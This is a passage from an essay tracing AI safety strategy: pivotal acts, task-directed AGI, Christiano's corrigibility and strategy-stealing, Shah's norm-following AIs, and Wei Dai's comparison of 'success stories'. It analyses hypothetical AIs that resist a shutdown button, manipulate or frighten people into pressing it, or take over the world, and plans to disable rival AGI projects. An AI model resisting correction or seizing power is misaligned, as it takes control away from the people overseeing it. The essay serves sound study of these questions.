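To do this, the AI has to understand the instruction, invent the scanning equipment (probably using molecular machines) and build computers fast enough to run the results. It also has to test the method without running whole simulated brains. A test that ran millions of them for ten seconds each might create millions of people and then kill them. Yudkowsky called harm to simulated minds "mindcrime".

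But the AI doesn't have to know what a good future would be, what humanity would want on reflection, or whether uploading anyone is wise. The operators and the uploaded researchers deal with those questions. The AI might not even need a detailed understanding of minds. Arbital describes a "behaviorist genie", which is excellent at physics and engineering but can use only simple models of people. Such an AI would have difficulty manipulating its programmers, and it wouldn't simulate people by accident. However, it would have to notice whenever it started to model a mind, and the restriction would rule out several obvious ways of teaching it what its users want. Christiano thought the idea was so unlikely to matter that it didn't deserve attention while there was anything more urgent to work on.

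The task still involves some human values. No simulation can copy a brain perfectly, because tiny differences grow, so somebody has to decide which errors are acceptable. *Faithful simulation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a small, systematic error in how the AI models serotonin, which could turn a researcher into a psychopath. Even what counts as the brain's function depends on what people care about. For example, a brain computes whether the number of its synapse activations is odd or even, but nobody would mind if a simulation got that wrong.

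Yudkowsky hoped that the AI could avoid such judgements by copying neurons and small groups of neurons faithfully, without knowing what the whole brain was for. But an error too small to matter in one neuron can matter a great deal if every neuron has it. Christiano suggested training another program to distinguish the simulation from the original by its behaviour, and accepting the simulation only if the program couldn't tell them apart.

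### An AI that takes the next order

After the upload, the operators still have an AI that will carry out their next order, which Arbital calls the obvious disadvantage of a task-directed AGI. Its users face temptation for as long as they use it, whereas the makers of a sovereign face it mainly during development, when they could give the AI selfish goals but may not yet have much power over anyone else. Bostrom had made a similar comparison between genies and sovereigns. Arbital therefore describes autonomous AGI as the hardest kind of Friendly AI to build and the one with "the least moral hazard".

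So the plan makes the machine easier to align by relying more on the people who run it. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017, describes what those people would need. It assesses the organisation rather than the type of AI it builds.

MIRI presented the plan as its own strategy in its fundraising appeal that December. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-term future. People would need time to work out what they wanted from such a future, and they wouldn't have that time while any of several projects might build a dangerous AGI. Somebody therefore had to end what MIRI called the acute risk period. MIRI thought the most promising way was a minimal aligned AGI, able to do that job and not much more, operated by a project careful enough to use it well.

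This removed one of the faults Wei Dai found in the older plan, since MIRI no longer had to settle the philosophy of ethics before it could launch anything. But the project still needed a lead over everyone else, and a few people would still hold enormous power. Wei Dai also doubted that the world would be safe once they had used that power.

### Critch's objection

For some years few people outside MIRI's circle used the term. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* describes starting to hear it only in 2020, and more often after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. It suggests that most people had picked up the meaning from context without reading Arbital's definition. They often took a pivotal act to be something violent, such as destroying every rival's hardware.

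Andrew Critch, a researcher who had earlier worked at MIRI, criticised the idea in April 2022. He thought the intention to perform a pivotal act would do harm long before anyone had an AGI. If a company plans to shut down its competitors by force, those competitors have a reason to hurry, hide their work and refuse to cooperate. The company's own staff may also become suspicious of colleagues who are prepared to impose their will on the world.

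Critch also thought the argument for pivotal acts contained a mistake. The world may need some event that ends the danger, but it doesn't follow that one group must cause that event alone. For instance, a company could show governments convincing evidence of the danger, and governments could then restrict AI development with authority that no company has.

The best reply to Critch's objection is that governments may not act. If Yudkowsky was right about how badly civilisation was handling the problem, waiting for a legitimate process could mean waiting until somebody built an unsafe AGI. The objection is also much stronger against some pivotal acts than others. Uploading fifty volunteers doesn't attack anyone, although competitors might reasonably worry about what the volunteers would do next. I think Critch was right about the intention to disable rivals, because the plan depends on having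 a lead and that intention gives rivals a reason to catch up.

By June 2022, when he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky had little hope for the plan. He wrote that he would settle for an imperfectly aligned AI if it could carry out a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he didn't think anybody was on course to build even that. His answer to the question he had asked on Arbital was also discouraging. He argued that nobody had named a decisive act that needed only a weak, safe AI because no such act existed.

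### MIRI's turn to a halt

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress enough in time, and it wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood such systems far better. In its communications strategy that May, MIRI said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case to the general public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

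A halt would do the job MIRI had once intended for a task-directed AGI, but governments would achieve this without any AGI. This is much closer to the process Critch had recommended, and it depends on governments, in which Yudkowsky had placed little hope. Arbital lists a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of a pivotal act. People would still have to use the time gained to solve alignment. Yudkowsky now suggests using it to make humans more intelligent, as Wei Dai had proposed in 2011.

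## Corrigible AIs that compete and AIs that follow human norms

MIRI's plan needed one careful project to get ahead of everybody else. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah worked on ways to reach a good future without anyone having to win a race. Wei Dai's 2019 list includes a version of each, called the Corrigible Contender and the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver. Christiano wanted AIs that would serve their users as effectively as an unaligned AI pursues its own goals, so that careful people wouldn't fall behind. Shah wanted AIs that followed human norms and would speed up progress while people stayed in charge.

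### Agents that leave the long term to people

Preferences range from narrow to broad. A chess player, for example, may want to castle on this move, keep her bishop, win the game, earn people's respect by winning, and live a fulfilling life. Christiano used a similar example in Arbital's *Act based agents*, though he admitted that he couldn't say exactly where narrow preferences ended. He described AIs that would act on what their users want in the near future and leave the distant results to the users. He called them act-based agents, a name he credited to Yudkowsky.

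Arbital lists three versions of an act-based agent, which might do whatever its user would most approve of, whatever the user would tell it to do, or whatever the user would prefer it to do. When arranging an appointment, such an agent learns that the user wants Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone, but it doesn't decide that the user would be happier in another job and cancel the meeting.

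Christiano thought this would make mistakes less dangerous, as he also argued about his pseudo-genie. An AI that understands people only vaguely may get many details wrong, but it will ask the user what to do without manipulating the answer, and the user can then correct the details. He pictured the right behaviour as surrounded by a "massive crater" of behaviour that is good enough, so developers would not have to get it exactly right.

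The drawback is that an act-based agent has only as much foresight as its user, so Christiano wanted users to be nearly the equals of their AIs. He thought it was fine for a person to take a few days to judge a decision that an AI made in seconds. Users could also take advice from other act-based agents, or leave decisions to people they trusted. In 2011 Wei Dai had wanted to make people more capable before building the AI, whereas Christiano expected people and AIs to improve together. He meant the arrangement to last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was then.

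Act-based agents are genies on a loose definition, because people still choose the long-term strategy. Christiano granted this in his exchange with Yudkowsky, but he didn't like the label. He also pointed out that the people in charge would have many other AIs to help them.

### Two meanings of "corrigible"

Christiano took the word "corrigible" from MIRI and changed its meaning. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have an incentive to resist. They wanted the AI to let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and not to deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure any new system it built was as easy to correct.

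Soares and colleagues studied a simple case, an AI with a shutdown button. Suppose its utility function gives 10 for finishing its work and 0 for shutting down. The AI has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If the designers raise the value of shutting down to 20, the AI has a reason to press the button itself, or to frighten somebody into pressing it. If they set both values at 10, the AI has no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown, but also no reason to repair the button or to put one in the next machine it builds. Soares and colleagues analysed several proposals to avoid these problems. None met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open" in the abstract, which MIRI (2014) posted in *New paper*.

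Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, used the word "in the broadest possible sense", which covers much more than accepting an off switch. He wanted an AI that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed, make better decisions, and get resources and keep control of them.

Christiano thought that an act-based agent, which tries to satisfy its overseer's present wishes, would need no special machinery to be corrigible. The overseer presumably wishes to be able to correct the agent, and when the overseer presses the shutdown button, the agent turns off because the overseer wants it to. Soares and colleagues had started with an agent that has goals of its own and looked for a way to make it accept correction.

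Christiano's optimism about alignment depended heavily on how an AI behaves when it has learned people's preferences with a few errors. An AI that pursues its faulty version of their long-term values has a reason to protect that version and build successors that share it, so a small error can turn the AI against people. But a corrigible AI can predict that people would want it to correct the errors, and it would want its successors to be more accurate. Christiano therefore expected corrigible AIs to become more corrigible over time, and described corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction".

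Yudkowsky worried that an AI might seem corrigible while less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same principle after becoming more intelligent. Christiano replied that corrigibility would be part of how the AI reasoned, rather than a principle it would stop to consider. But he granted that whatever an AI learns in training can fail in new situations, and that learning to be corrigible isn't adequate protection against such failures.

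Max Harms, who argued in 2024 for making corrigibility an AI's only goal, agrees that an almost corrigible AI would help people improve it, but he doubts that corrigibility will appear automatically in an AI trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences. Experiments might settle part of this dispute, but according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Harms, researchers have done essentially none on corrigibility as a sole goal.

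In September 2019, Wei Dai found a case in which the two meanings of "corrigible" conflict. By then Christiano had explained that "short-term preferences" meant what a user would want to happen soon if he had plenty of time to think about it. These preferences can differ from what he wants now, just as a chess program's choice after a long search can differ from its first guess. If the AI concludes that its user, after reflection, would want it to keep running, it might resist when he tries to turn it off, which is what Soares and colleagues wanted to prevent.

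Christiano answered that corrigibility is only one thing a user may want on reflection, and that people might be wise to require it in every case as a precaution. Wei Dai replied that, without such a precaution, the AI would also have to learn how its user reflects, and nobody had shown that this was easy. Christiano agreed that people would still need the AI to be trying to do the right thing, and thought this was where failure was most likely. Wei Dai's point weakens the argument about the crater, which depends on the AI needing to understand little about people.

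### Keeping up with unaligned AIs

A safe AI won't help much if careless people's AIs outperform it. Christiano therefore wanted aligned AIs to be as capable as any others.

He proposed building them through iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving the parts to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a faster assistant to give the same answers as the whole team. The person works with copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats. Shah (2020) reported in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* that many people doubted this would work for every task, because some thinking seems to require a lot of context and flashes of intuition.

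Even if developers can build such AIs, people might still lose control of the future to unaligned ones. Ten days after Wei Dai published his list of success stories, Christiano (2019) described the conditions under which people would keep their share of influence, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence". Money and knowledge are flexible because people can use them later for whatever they turn out to want.

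The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts a player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if she were second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The first player doesn't have to watch her opponent to do this. Christiano likewise expected aligned AIs to use a method of finding strategies as good as the one unaligned AIs use, rather than to observe those AIs and imitate them.

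Suppose unaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources, and 99 groups of people control 1% each. If every group can use its resources as effectively as the AIs do, all 100 parties should end up with equal influence. People will then still have 99% of the influence, without anyone having to take over the world or perform a pivotal act.

Christiano thought the assumption was mostly true, but his post was largely about how it could fail. He was most concerned about alignment itself, because if people can't make aligned AIs as capable as unaligned ones, they can't carry out equally good strategies.

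People might also use their share badly. Many care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI might, and Christiano thought this could give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage. He worried more that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Other exceptions concern strategies that people would refuse to copy. Anyone who wants a universe without life can take risks that would be insane for everybody else, and Christiano agreed that this was an advantage. Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI's most effective way to gain resources might involve creating large numbers of suffering minds. He added that an AI might do this so that people couldn't copy it, but Christiano wasn't sure that was possible. One later reviewer found these exceptions more persuasive than Christiano's conclusion and thought the assumption was mostly false.

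Wei Dai thought corrigibility conflicted with competitiveness in a more basic way. He didn't see how an AI could keep up with unaligned AIs that plan far ahead with superhuman skill if it relied on its user to decide which resources are worth having. Christiano answered that a user who expects other agents' resources to be more useful than his own will want his AI to do what they are doing. Wei Dai objected that the user might know this and still be unable to act on it. He imagined playing chess against a superhuman AI. He could see it getting better positions, but could do nothing about it unless he handed every decision to an AI of his own that played directly to win. Christiano's answer is good for a user with a general aim, such as making money and keeping control of it. It is less convincing when the user can't tell which resources matter, because the AI must then either act on judgements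 he can't check or fall behind.

Wei Dai also pointed out that if people couldn't make the assumption true, it would be better to seek a lead large enough to prevent unaligned AIs, or to persuade the world's governments to prevent them. MIRI has tried both at different times.

### Learning what not to do

Shah wrote "Following human norms" for his series *Value Learning* while he was a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The series began with the problem of giving an AI the correct utility function. Because this is so difficult, Shah then questioned whether an AI needed one.

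Shah expected ordinary research to keep teaching machines what to do, but catastrophes happen when a machine doesn't know what not to do. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things, and a cleaner knows not to smash the vases even if nobody has mentioned them. He wanted AIs to learn norms like these. Norms belong to groups, so an AI that learned them wouldn't have to combine many people's separate values. Norms also rule out some behaviour without picking one best course of action.

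People seem to learn their society's norms fairly well, even though they don't fully know their own values. Shah took this as a sign that the problem could be solved. He claimed that learning norms was easier than learning all human values, but did not claim that it was easier than building a corrigible AI.

An AI could learn some norms from the state of its surroundings. If a room has an unbroken vase and a clean carpet, people have probably been avoiding the vase and taking off muddy shoes. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019) announced two posts from February 2019 in which Shah described a method for drawing such conclusions. He also hoped to build on research in which an AI joins a team it has never practised with, for example in soccer, and must work out how the others play.

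An AI can follow a norm and still do harm. One commenter imagined a robot that won't enter a burning flat to help someone, because it has learned not to enter private property without an invitation. Shah agreed that an AI that took written rules literally would make many such mistakes, and said an AI would also have to learn from how people speak and behave.

Norms may also stop working when the AI is much more capable than the people who developed them. Another commenter gave the example of a society that encourages everyone to say interesting things. People can be only moderately interesting, but a superhuman AI might find a sequence of words that in effect hacks the listener's brain. Shah accepted that this could happen, and thought norms would have to change as fast as the world did, because an AI with a fixed list of prohibitions would probably find something nearly as bad that the list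 didn't cover.

### The Long Reflection

Shah's AIs would be tools that help people make better decisions and invent better technology. If people still wanted an AI that settles space and arranges it according to human values without supervision, they would first spend a period of reflection working out their values, then solve alignment for AIs that pursue goals, and only then build the AI. The Singularity Institute's original project would therefore come last, after people have had time to decide whether they want it.

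In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, Shah recalled a similar idea, a "Great Deliberation" in which people stabilise the world and then decide what to do. Wei Dai connected it to the Long Reflection, a proposal by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and Shah thought the two were the same. During the Long Reflection, humanity would be safe from immediate catastrophe and take as long as it needed to work out what future to aim for before doing anything it couldn't undo. In 2019 Wei Dai knew of no detailed account, but had heard that both philosophers would discuss it in forthcoming books.

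Wei Dai assumed that strong global coordination would keep the world safe while people reflect, by stopping anyone from building an unaligned AI. Shah called coordination "a free variable". He thought people might not need much of it if norm-following AIs turn out to be as competitive as any others, but would need a great deal if powerful unaligned AIs turn out to be very easy to build. In the first case, Shah's version depends on the same kind of competitiveness that Christiano wanted.

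Shah had introduced his route by writing that "the success story is primarily around accelerating our rate of progress". When Wei Dai couldn't find his source for the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, Shah suggested this post, or possibly something Shah had said in 2018. Wei Dai thanked him and added that Shah's use of "success story" had given him the idea to write his own post.

This is unusually direct evidence of influence, since Wei Dai identified the phrase and said how he used it. But he had already raised the underlying question in 2011, when he asked Armstrong about oracles. Shah was answering the same sort of question about norm-following AIs.

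### Many AIs and no winner

Shah compared his success story to the one in Comprehensive AI Services, a model that Eric Drexler published through Bostrom's institute in 2019. Drexler expected many specialised AI services to do the work that other writers had assigned to a single AGI. One service might design proteins and another translate documents, just as one person becomes an AI researcher and another a plumber. Together the services could do any task, including developing new services, so AI could improve very quickly without any one system rewriting itself. Critics replied that a single integrated system would eventually outperform a collection of parts. In his review, Shah connected this dispute to the older one about tool AI, and noted that Drexler's model makes the traditional risks less likely but may bring new ones. Wei Dai left the model off his list, partly because he found it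 hard to picture as a success story.

Christiano and Drexler both expected many AIs to exist at once, with no project far enough ahead to dominate the others. Shah's route also works in such a world, though it might need governments to keep the dangerous AIs out. MIRI's plan for a pivotal act assumed instead that one project could get a decisive lead.

Much of this depends on takeoff speed. If one AI went from human-level to far superhuman in three weeks, the groups in the strategy-stealing argument wouldn't have comparable AIs in time to use comparable strategies. Shah's norms wouldn't have time to adapt either. Shah reported in his review that two recent posts had argued forcefully for a continuous takeoff and drawn little response, although many researchers still disagreed.

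A world of many AIs would also need binding agreements. A commenter on Christiano's *Corrigibility* asked whether corrigible AIs could make them. If a user can always override his AI, other AIs can't trust its promises more than they trust him. Christiano thought people should treat making binding agreements as a separate problem from delegating work to an AI. He imagined an AI that would enforce a treaty and answer to a court, so that neither side could override it alone. But somebody would still have to set up a court that both sides could trust, and he acknowledged that this would raise the same questions.

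## The 2019 classification of success stories

Christiano and Shah both wanted safe AI, but they expected people to use it in very different ways. An AI that competes for resources on its user's behalf raises different research problems from one that helps cure diseases while governments hold back anything more dangerous. Wei Dai began *AI Safety Success Stories* by noting that safety researchers often describe their long-term goal as building "safe and efficient AIs" but don't all mean the same thing by it. He suggested asking them for their success stories, the scenarios in which their line of research contributes to a good outcome.

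Suppose a safety method makes an AI 10% slower to improve. A researcher who expects one careful project to be years ahead of everyone else may be delighted with it, while a colleague who expects a hundred companies to compete may think it nearly useless. They may agree about everything the method does but disagree about its value because they expect different numbers of competitors.

Wei Dai also thought that people who knew the stories could more easily compare how ambitious and difficult different lines of research were, and he hoped this would help groups working on AI risk coordinate. He described five common stories, roughly in the order he had come across them over the years. He asked readers for better names, more stories and more ways to compare the stories.

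### The five stories

The first story is the Sovereign Singleton, in which an autonomous AGI of superhuman intelligence takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values. The specification can be indirect, as with coherent extrapolated volition. Wei Dai also calls this AGI "Friendly AI", and the story is essentially the Singularity Institute's 2011 plan.

A Pivotal Tool is an oracle or task-directed AGI. People use it for a pivotal but limited act, after which it stops and waits for more instructions. Yudkowsky's plan to upload fifty researchers would be an example. Karnofsky used "tool" differently, for a system that never carries out anything, so his term excludes task-directed AGI.

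The Corrigible Contender, which resembles Christiano's act-based agents, has no long-term preferences of its own. It acts on its understanding of what a person or group wants in the short term. It has to compete with similar AGIs that serve other people, and with any unaligned AGIs that exist, for resources and ultimately for influence over the future of the universe.

In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, the world's major powers agree to limit the development or use of AI, and safety researchers use the extra time to work out how to build an AGI that is both very safe and highly capable. Meanwhile, people use safer and more limited AIs to cure diseases and solve urgent scientific and technical problems. These AIs don't have to be the most capable or efficient possible. Wei Dai thought that using them might be politically advisable, morally right or both. He didn't elaborate, but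 people would presumably be more willing to wait for advanced AI if they were getting new medicines in the meantime. The agreement between governments, rather than the AI, is supposed to stop people from building something dangerous.

In the last story, a project that is ahead of its competitors builds Research Assistants to increase its lead. A Research Assistant might be an oracle, an AI that imitates a human researcher, or even a narrow program that makes money for the project to spend on computers and staff. As an invented example, suppose a project is three months ahead and its assistants let it work 50% faster. In the next year it does 18 months' worth of work while its competitors, who have no assistants, do 12, so its lead grows to nine months. The research can be about making AI safer or more capable, so a project could increase its lead without becoming any safer.

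The last two stories are incomplete, because in both, people still have to build the AI that will shape the long-term future. Wei Dai wrote that Research Assistants could help bring about one of the other, "more definitive" stories.

### The comparison table

Wei Dai compared the five stories on seven points:

| | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Research Assistant |
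|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How autonomous the AI is | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Ambition and difficulty of the safety work | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| How far the story relies on human safety | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability lead needed over other agents | High | High | None | None | Low |
| Can afford to lose some capability for safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
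| Needs strong coordination between countries | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Controlled access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In the original, he also coloured the cells by how hard each condition would be to achieve, from green (relatively easy) through yellow and pink to violet.

Autonomy means operating without a human in the loop. A Sovereign Singleton makes its own decisions after its designers switch it on, while a Pivotal Tool acts only on human orders.

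The second row gives Wei Dai's own estimates of how hard the safety problems in each story are, and he invited people to disagree with them. The estimates mostly rise with autonomy. He rated the difficulty low or medium for the three low-autonomy AIs, high for the Corrigible Contender and very high for the Sovereign Singleton.

"Human safety", the least familiar idea in the table, means how reliably people keep good values and judgement when they have great power or face new situations. In an earlier post, Wei Dai had described several ways people might fail even if their AIs were trying to help. AIs could give them power faster than their moral development could keep up, or offer new pleasures that some people couldn't resist, like much stronger versions of addictive video games. An AI that sincerely tried to answer a moral question might produce a wrong but extremely persuasive argument.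 And an AI trying to work out what people most wanted might in effect search for cases in which applying their values leads to absurd answers. Wei Dai called these adversarial examples, a machine-learning term for inputs that cause a system to make mistakes, such as a slightly altered photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels as a gibbon. His ratings in this row are subjective too, because each story depends on different aspects of human safety.

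The fourth row shows whether the safe AI has to be more capable than the other agents in the world. A "Yes" in the fifth row means the story could still succeed even if safety measures made the AI less capable than an unaligned one built with similar resources and technology. The sixth row covers cooperation between countries to stop anyone from building an unaligned competitor. "Controlled access" means only a small number of people can use the safe AI.

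The fifth row mostly follows from the fourth and sixth. A project can accept a less capable AI if it is far ahead, as in the first two stories, or if governments are holding its competitors back, as in the fourth. The Corrigible Contender has neither advantage, so it can't accept a loss of capability. A Research Assistant needs a small lead and can accept some loss. The table therefore contains fewer than seven independent comparisons, and anyone who disputes an entry about leads or coordination probably has reason to reconsider the corresponding entry in the fifth row.

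### A Pivotal Tool and a Corrigible Contender, row by row

Suppose a project uses a Pivotal Tool to upload fifty researchers. The tool has low autonomy because the operators choose the job and the tool stops when it is done. The safety problem is of medium difficulty because the tool has to understand this job but not everything that people value. "Medium" is relative to the other stories, since according to Arbital even a task-directed AGI would probably be extremely hard to align.

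The story relies heavily on human safety, since the operators will still have an obedient and extremely powerful AI after the upload. It requires a large lead because a competitor could otherwise build an unsafe AGI first. The lead also lets the project accept a less capable AI in return for safety. The story doesn't require global coordination, since the project acts alone. It does require controlled access, because anyone else with such a tool could order a different pivotal act.

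The Corrigible Contender's column describes a world with many more competing AIs. For example, a shipping company's AI might negotiate contracts, plan routes and defend the company's computers while other companies' AIs do the same. Its autonomy is medium because it does most of this without waiting for orders, but the owners still decide the company's purpose. The safety problem is harder than for a Pivotal Tool because the AI must serve its owners well in thousands of different situations. Reliance on human safety is high because the owners might choose bad long-term aims or let somebody talk them into giving up control.

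The company only needs an AI about as good as its competitors' AIs. It can't tolerate a less capable one for long, and no global agreement protects it. The story also doesn't limit access to a few people. According to Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, people keep most of the influence over the future only if those who control most of the resources have aligned AIs, so restricting these AIs to a few projects would defeat the purpose.

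In Wei Dai's ratings, the Corrigible Contender is the only story that makes high demands on both AI safety and human safety. Its advantage is that nobody has to win a race or negotiate a treaty.

### Why competitors worry about the cost of safety

Wei Dai observed that making an AI less capable worries the people working towards contenders more than it worries the people who want a singleton. At first sight this is surprising, because those who want a singleton need to be far ahead of everyone else. He thought he understood the reason better after making the comparison.

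People who aim for a singleton believe that one project could get a large lead and give up part of it to make its AI safe. Once the AI had taken control, or had prevented anyone else from building a rival, any further loss of competitiveness would hardly matter because no serious competitors would remain. A contender still has competitors, so it has to accept that loss for as long as the competition lasts.

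Safety measures that slow an AI's growth only slightly can eventually leave it far behind a competitor. Suppose, in an example that is not Wei Dai's, that two AIs start with equal resources. The first has no safety measures and doubles its resources every year. The second has safety measures that reduce its growth to 0.9 doublings a year. After ten years the first has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times what it started with, and the second has 2⁹, or 512, times. The second AI's share of their combined resources has fallen from a half to a third, and after twenty years it is down to a fifth.

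Without a competitor, the safer AI's slower growth only delays it. It reaches 1,024 times its original resources after about 11.1 years instead of ten, and it ends up with the same influence. That 13-month delay is trivial for a project meant to shape the next billion years.

The result depends on the safety measures slowing the second AI's growth every year. If they instead took away a tenth of its resources at the start and then let it grow at full speed, it would still have 90% as much as its competitor after ten years or a hundred. A contender could probably tolerate that. A singleton project can tolerate only a limited delay too, because a project that is six months ahead can't spend a year on safety before launch unless its competitors also slow down.

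### The stories he left out

Wei Dai omitted the Sovereign Contender and the Corrigible Singleton to save space, calling them straightforward recombinations of the other stories. A Sovereign Contender would pursue human values without asking anyone for instructions but have to compete with other AIs. A Corrigible Singleton would have no effective rivals and would act on its users' short-term preferences.

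He didn't rate the Sovereign Contender or the Corrigible Singleton, but the reasoning behind the table suggests some of their entries. A Sovereign Contender would need to solve the hardest safety problem in the table while losing almost no capability. A Corrigible Singleton could tolerate a larger loss, but a few people would control the most powerful agent in the world for as long as it obeyed them, so its reliance on human safety would be at least as high as the Pivotal Tool's.

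He also left out Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, partly because he wasn't sure that any safety researchers were aiming for it. This reason fits the post's purpose of helping researchers explain what they were trying to achieve.

### What happens after a pivotal act

The comparison left Wei Dai confused about the Pivotal Tool. He thought people might need years or decades after the pivotal act to finish solving alignment and to stop depending so heavily on human safety. He didn't see how the project would create a safe environment for that work.

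A commenter replied that some pivotal acts would solve this problem themselves. The commenter's example was fifty safety researchers running at 1,000 times normal speed, who could do decades of work before the outside world changed much. The commenter asked whether Wei Dai had in mind a pivotal act that would leave years of work to do in dangerous conditions.

Wei Dai's example was shutting down all rival AGI projects, perhaps by destroying or disabling their computers and preventing them from getting new ones. The commenter thought the world would then be much safer, even if alignment took decades. Wei Dai wasn't sure it would be much safer, because the project that did this would have an extremely powerful AI that took human commands, and many people and governments would want to get hold of it. The project would also have badly destabilised international politics by acting alone. He asked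 what the project would do next.

The commenter replied that a pivotal act, by definition, has to change the chance of winning drastically, so shutting down the rivals might not be a pivotal act if it didn't do that. This is correct, but it doesn't help a project decide what to do. The project can't know whether an act is pivotal until it has some idea of what will happen afterwards, which is what Wei Dai was asking about.

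They also disagreed about how seriously to take Arbital's examples. The commenter thought they were for teaching and knew of no research agenda tied to a particular pivotal act. Wei Dai believed they were realistic, in the sense that Yudkowsky, at least, would consider doing them if MIRI had a safe and powerful task-directed AGI. The commenter then explained that by "realistic" he meant likely. The most likely pivotal act would be the one that needed the smallest lead, and people might need an AGI to discover which one that was. If so, a project to build a Pivotal Tool depends on having a lead but can't know in advance how large that lead must be.

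### Research Assistants as a stepping stone

Wei Dai thought the table made the Research Assistant look particularly attractive as a stepping stone to a more definitive story, but he asked whether this conclusion was justified. The Research Assistant has low ratings for autonomy, safety difficulty and required lead, and it doesn't depend on a treaty. The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver looks almost as easy, except that it assumes global coordination.

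The comparison makes the Research Assistant look better than it should, though, because its column covers only the first part of a route. A project that uses Research Assistants to prepare for a Sovereign Singleton still has to solve the safety problem that Wei Dai rated as very hard, and one preparing for a Pivotal Tool still has to trust its operators. The assistants might make these problems easier, and they might turn a small lead into the large one that both stories require. But the table has no row for how much they would help, which is the main thing anyone would want to know before choosing this route.

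The finding is more useful for deciding the order of work. A project that doesn't yet know which of the definitive stories is possible could build assistants first and choose later, as long as the assistants help with safety at least as much as with capabilities.

### How much the stories rely on people

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, disputed Wei Dai's ratings for human safety. He found the whole row confusing, but thought the Pivotal Tool should be rated low instead of high.

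Another commenter defended the high rating by quoting Arbital on the "moral hazard" of a task-directed AGI, which can tempt its users for as long as they use it. The commenter added, "My understanding is that task AGI = genie = Pivotal Tool". The same commenter goes on to cite Wei Dai by name, so the equation is a reader's interpretation of Wei Dai's list. Wei Dai himself defines a Pivotal Tool as "an oracle or task AGI". Arbital counts oracles as one kind of task-directed AGI, so in its terms this definition covers the same systems as "task AGI" alone, but Bostrom had treated oracles and genies as separate castes.

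The commenter argued that people need better judgement when they control the long-term outcome, and that this problem grows as the AI becomes more task-like. Krueger answered that he had imagined highly competent, safety-conscious people using the tool for a pivotal act, or a series of them, to prevent the kinds of failure Wei Dai described. The commenter replied that the story would rely on those people just as much, although they would be less likely to fail.

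The commenter is right that a plan can rely heavily on people even if they are unlikely to fail. The row is about how much would go wrong if people's values or judgement did fail, and that would be a great deal in a story where a few operators command the most powerful AI in the world. But Krueger's objection matters to anyone using the table to choose a plan, because it is better to rely on people who are less likely to fail, and the table has no row for the quality of the people in charge.

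He also gave an example of such a command. It told the AI to give him the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects "for the foreseeable future", while disturbing the existing world order as little as possible and interpreting the whole command as he intended. This example supports the high rating because somebody would hold that power for years and would have to keep deciding which projects were unsafe.

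Another comment proposed changing Wei Dai's definition of the Corrigible Contender to make clear that "short-term preferences" meant preferences on reflection, as Christiano had recently explained. It also proposed lowering the story's reliance on human safety from high to medium, between the Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool, because an AI that acts on its users' considered preferences is less affected by their passing mistakes.

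The new wording would certainly have been clearer. The case for the lower rating is weaker because users still decide what they want in the long run, and a persuasive but mistaken argument could corrupt their reflection as well as their first reactions. The post still has the original wording and the high rating.

### What the stories leave open

A contributor to Shah's newsletter, who posted a draft summary in the comments, thought the list would help people decide what to work on, because they could ask of any approach to AI safety, "Where exactly does this help us?" The contributor suspected that most research would help only minimally in the long run.

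Donald Hobson, another commenter, doubted that researchers could make much use of the stories yet. He thought the field was at such an early stage that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories, and that people would have to work on AI safety in general until they found something that worked at all. He allowed for exceptions, such as work on satisficers, AIs that accept a good enough result instead of seeking the best one, which seemed less relevant to sovereigns. The reply was that particular stories do seem to motivate a lot of research, and that people who design safe oracles, for example, mainly have the Pivotal Tool in mind. Both points can be true, since research motivated by one story can still be useful for others.

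One commenter suggested adding "semi-success stories", in which some people survive and keep a significant part of what they value. A slow takeoff might lead to different sovereign AIs ruling different countries, some with values close to the best anyone could hope for and others with completely inhuman ones. Or an unfriendly AI might leave people alive, perhaps because it wanted to study them or didn't think killing them was worth the trouble. The commenter thought such outcomes were more natural than complete success. They would be hard to fit into Wei Dai's table, which doesn't rate how good the future would be if a story came true.

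A commenter in the thread asked whether a success story covers only how people develop AI and make it safe, or also who uses the AI and how. Readers who imagined different uses for the same technology might fill in the table differently and disagree about how safety research contributes to each success. The commenter suggested describing the stories in more detail.

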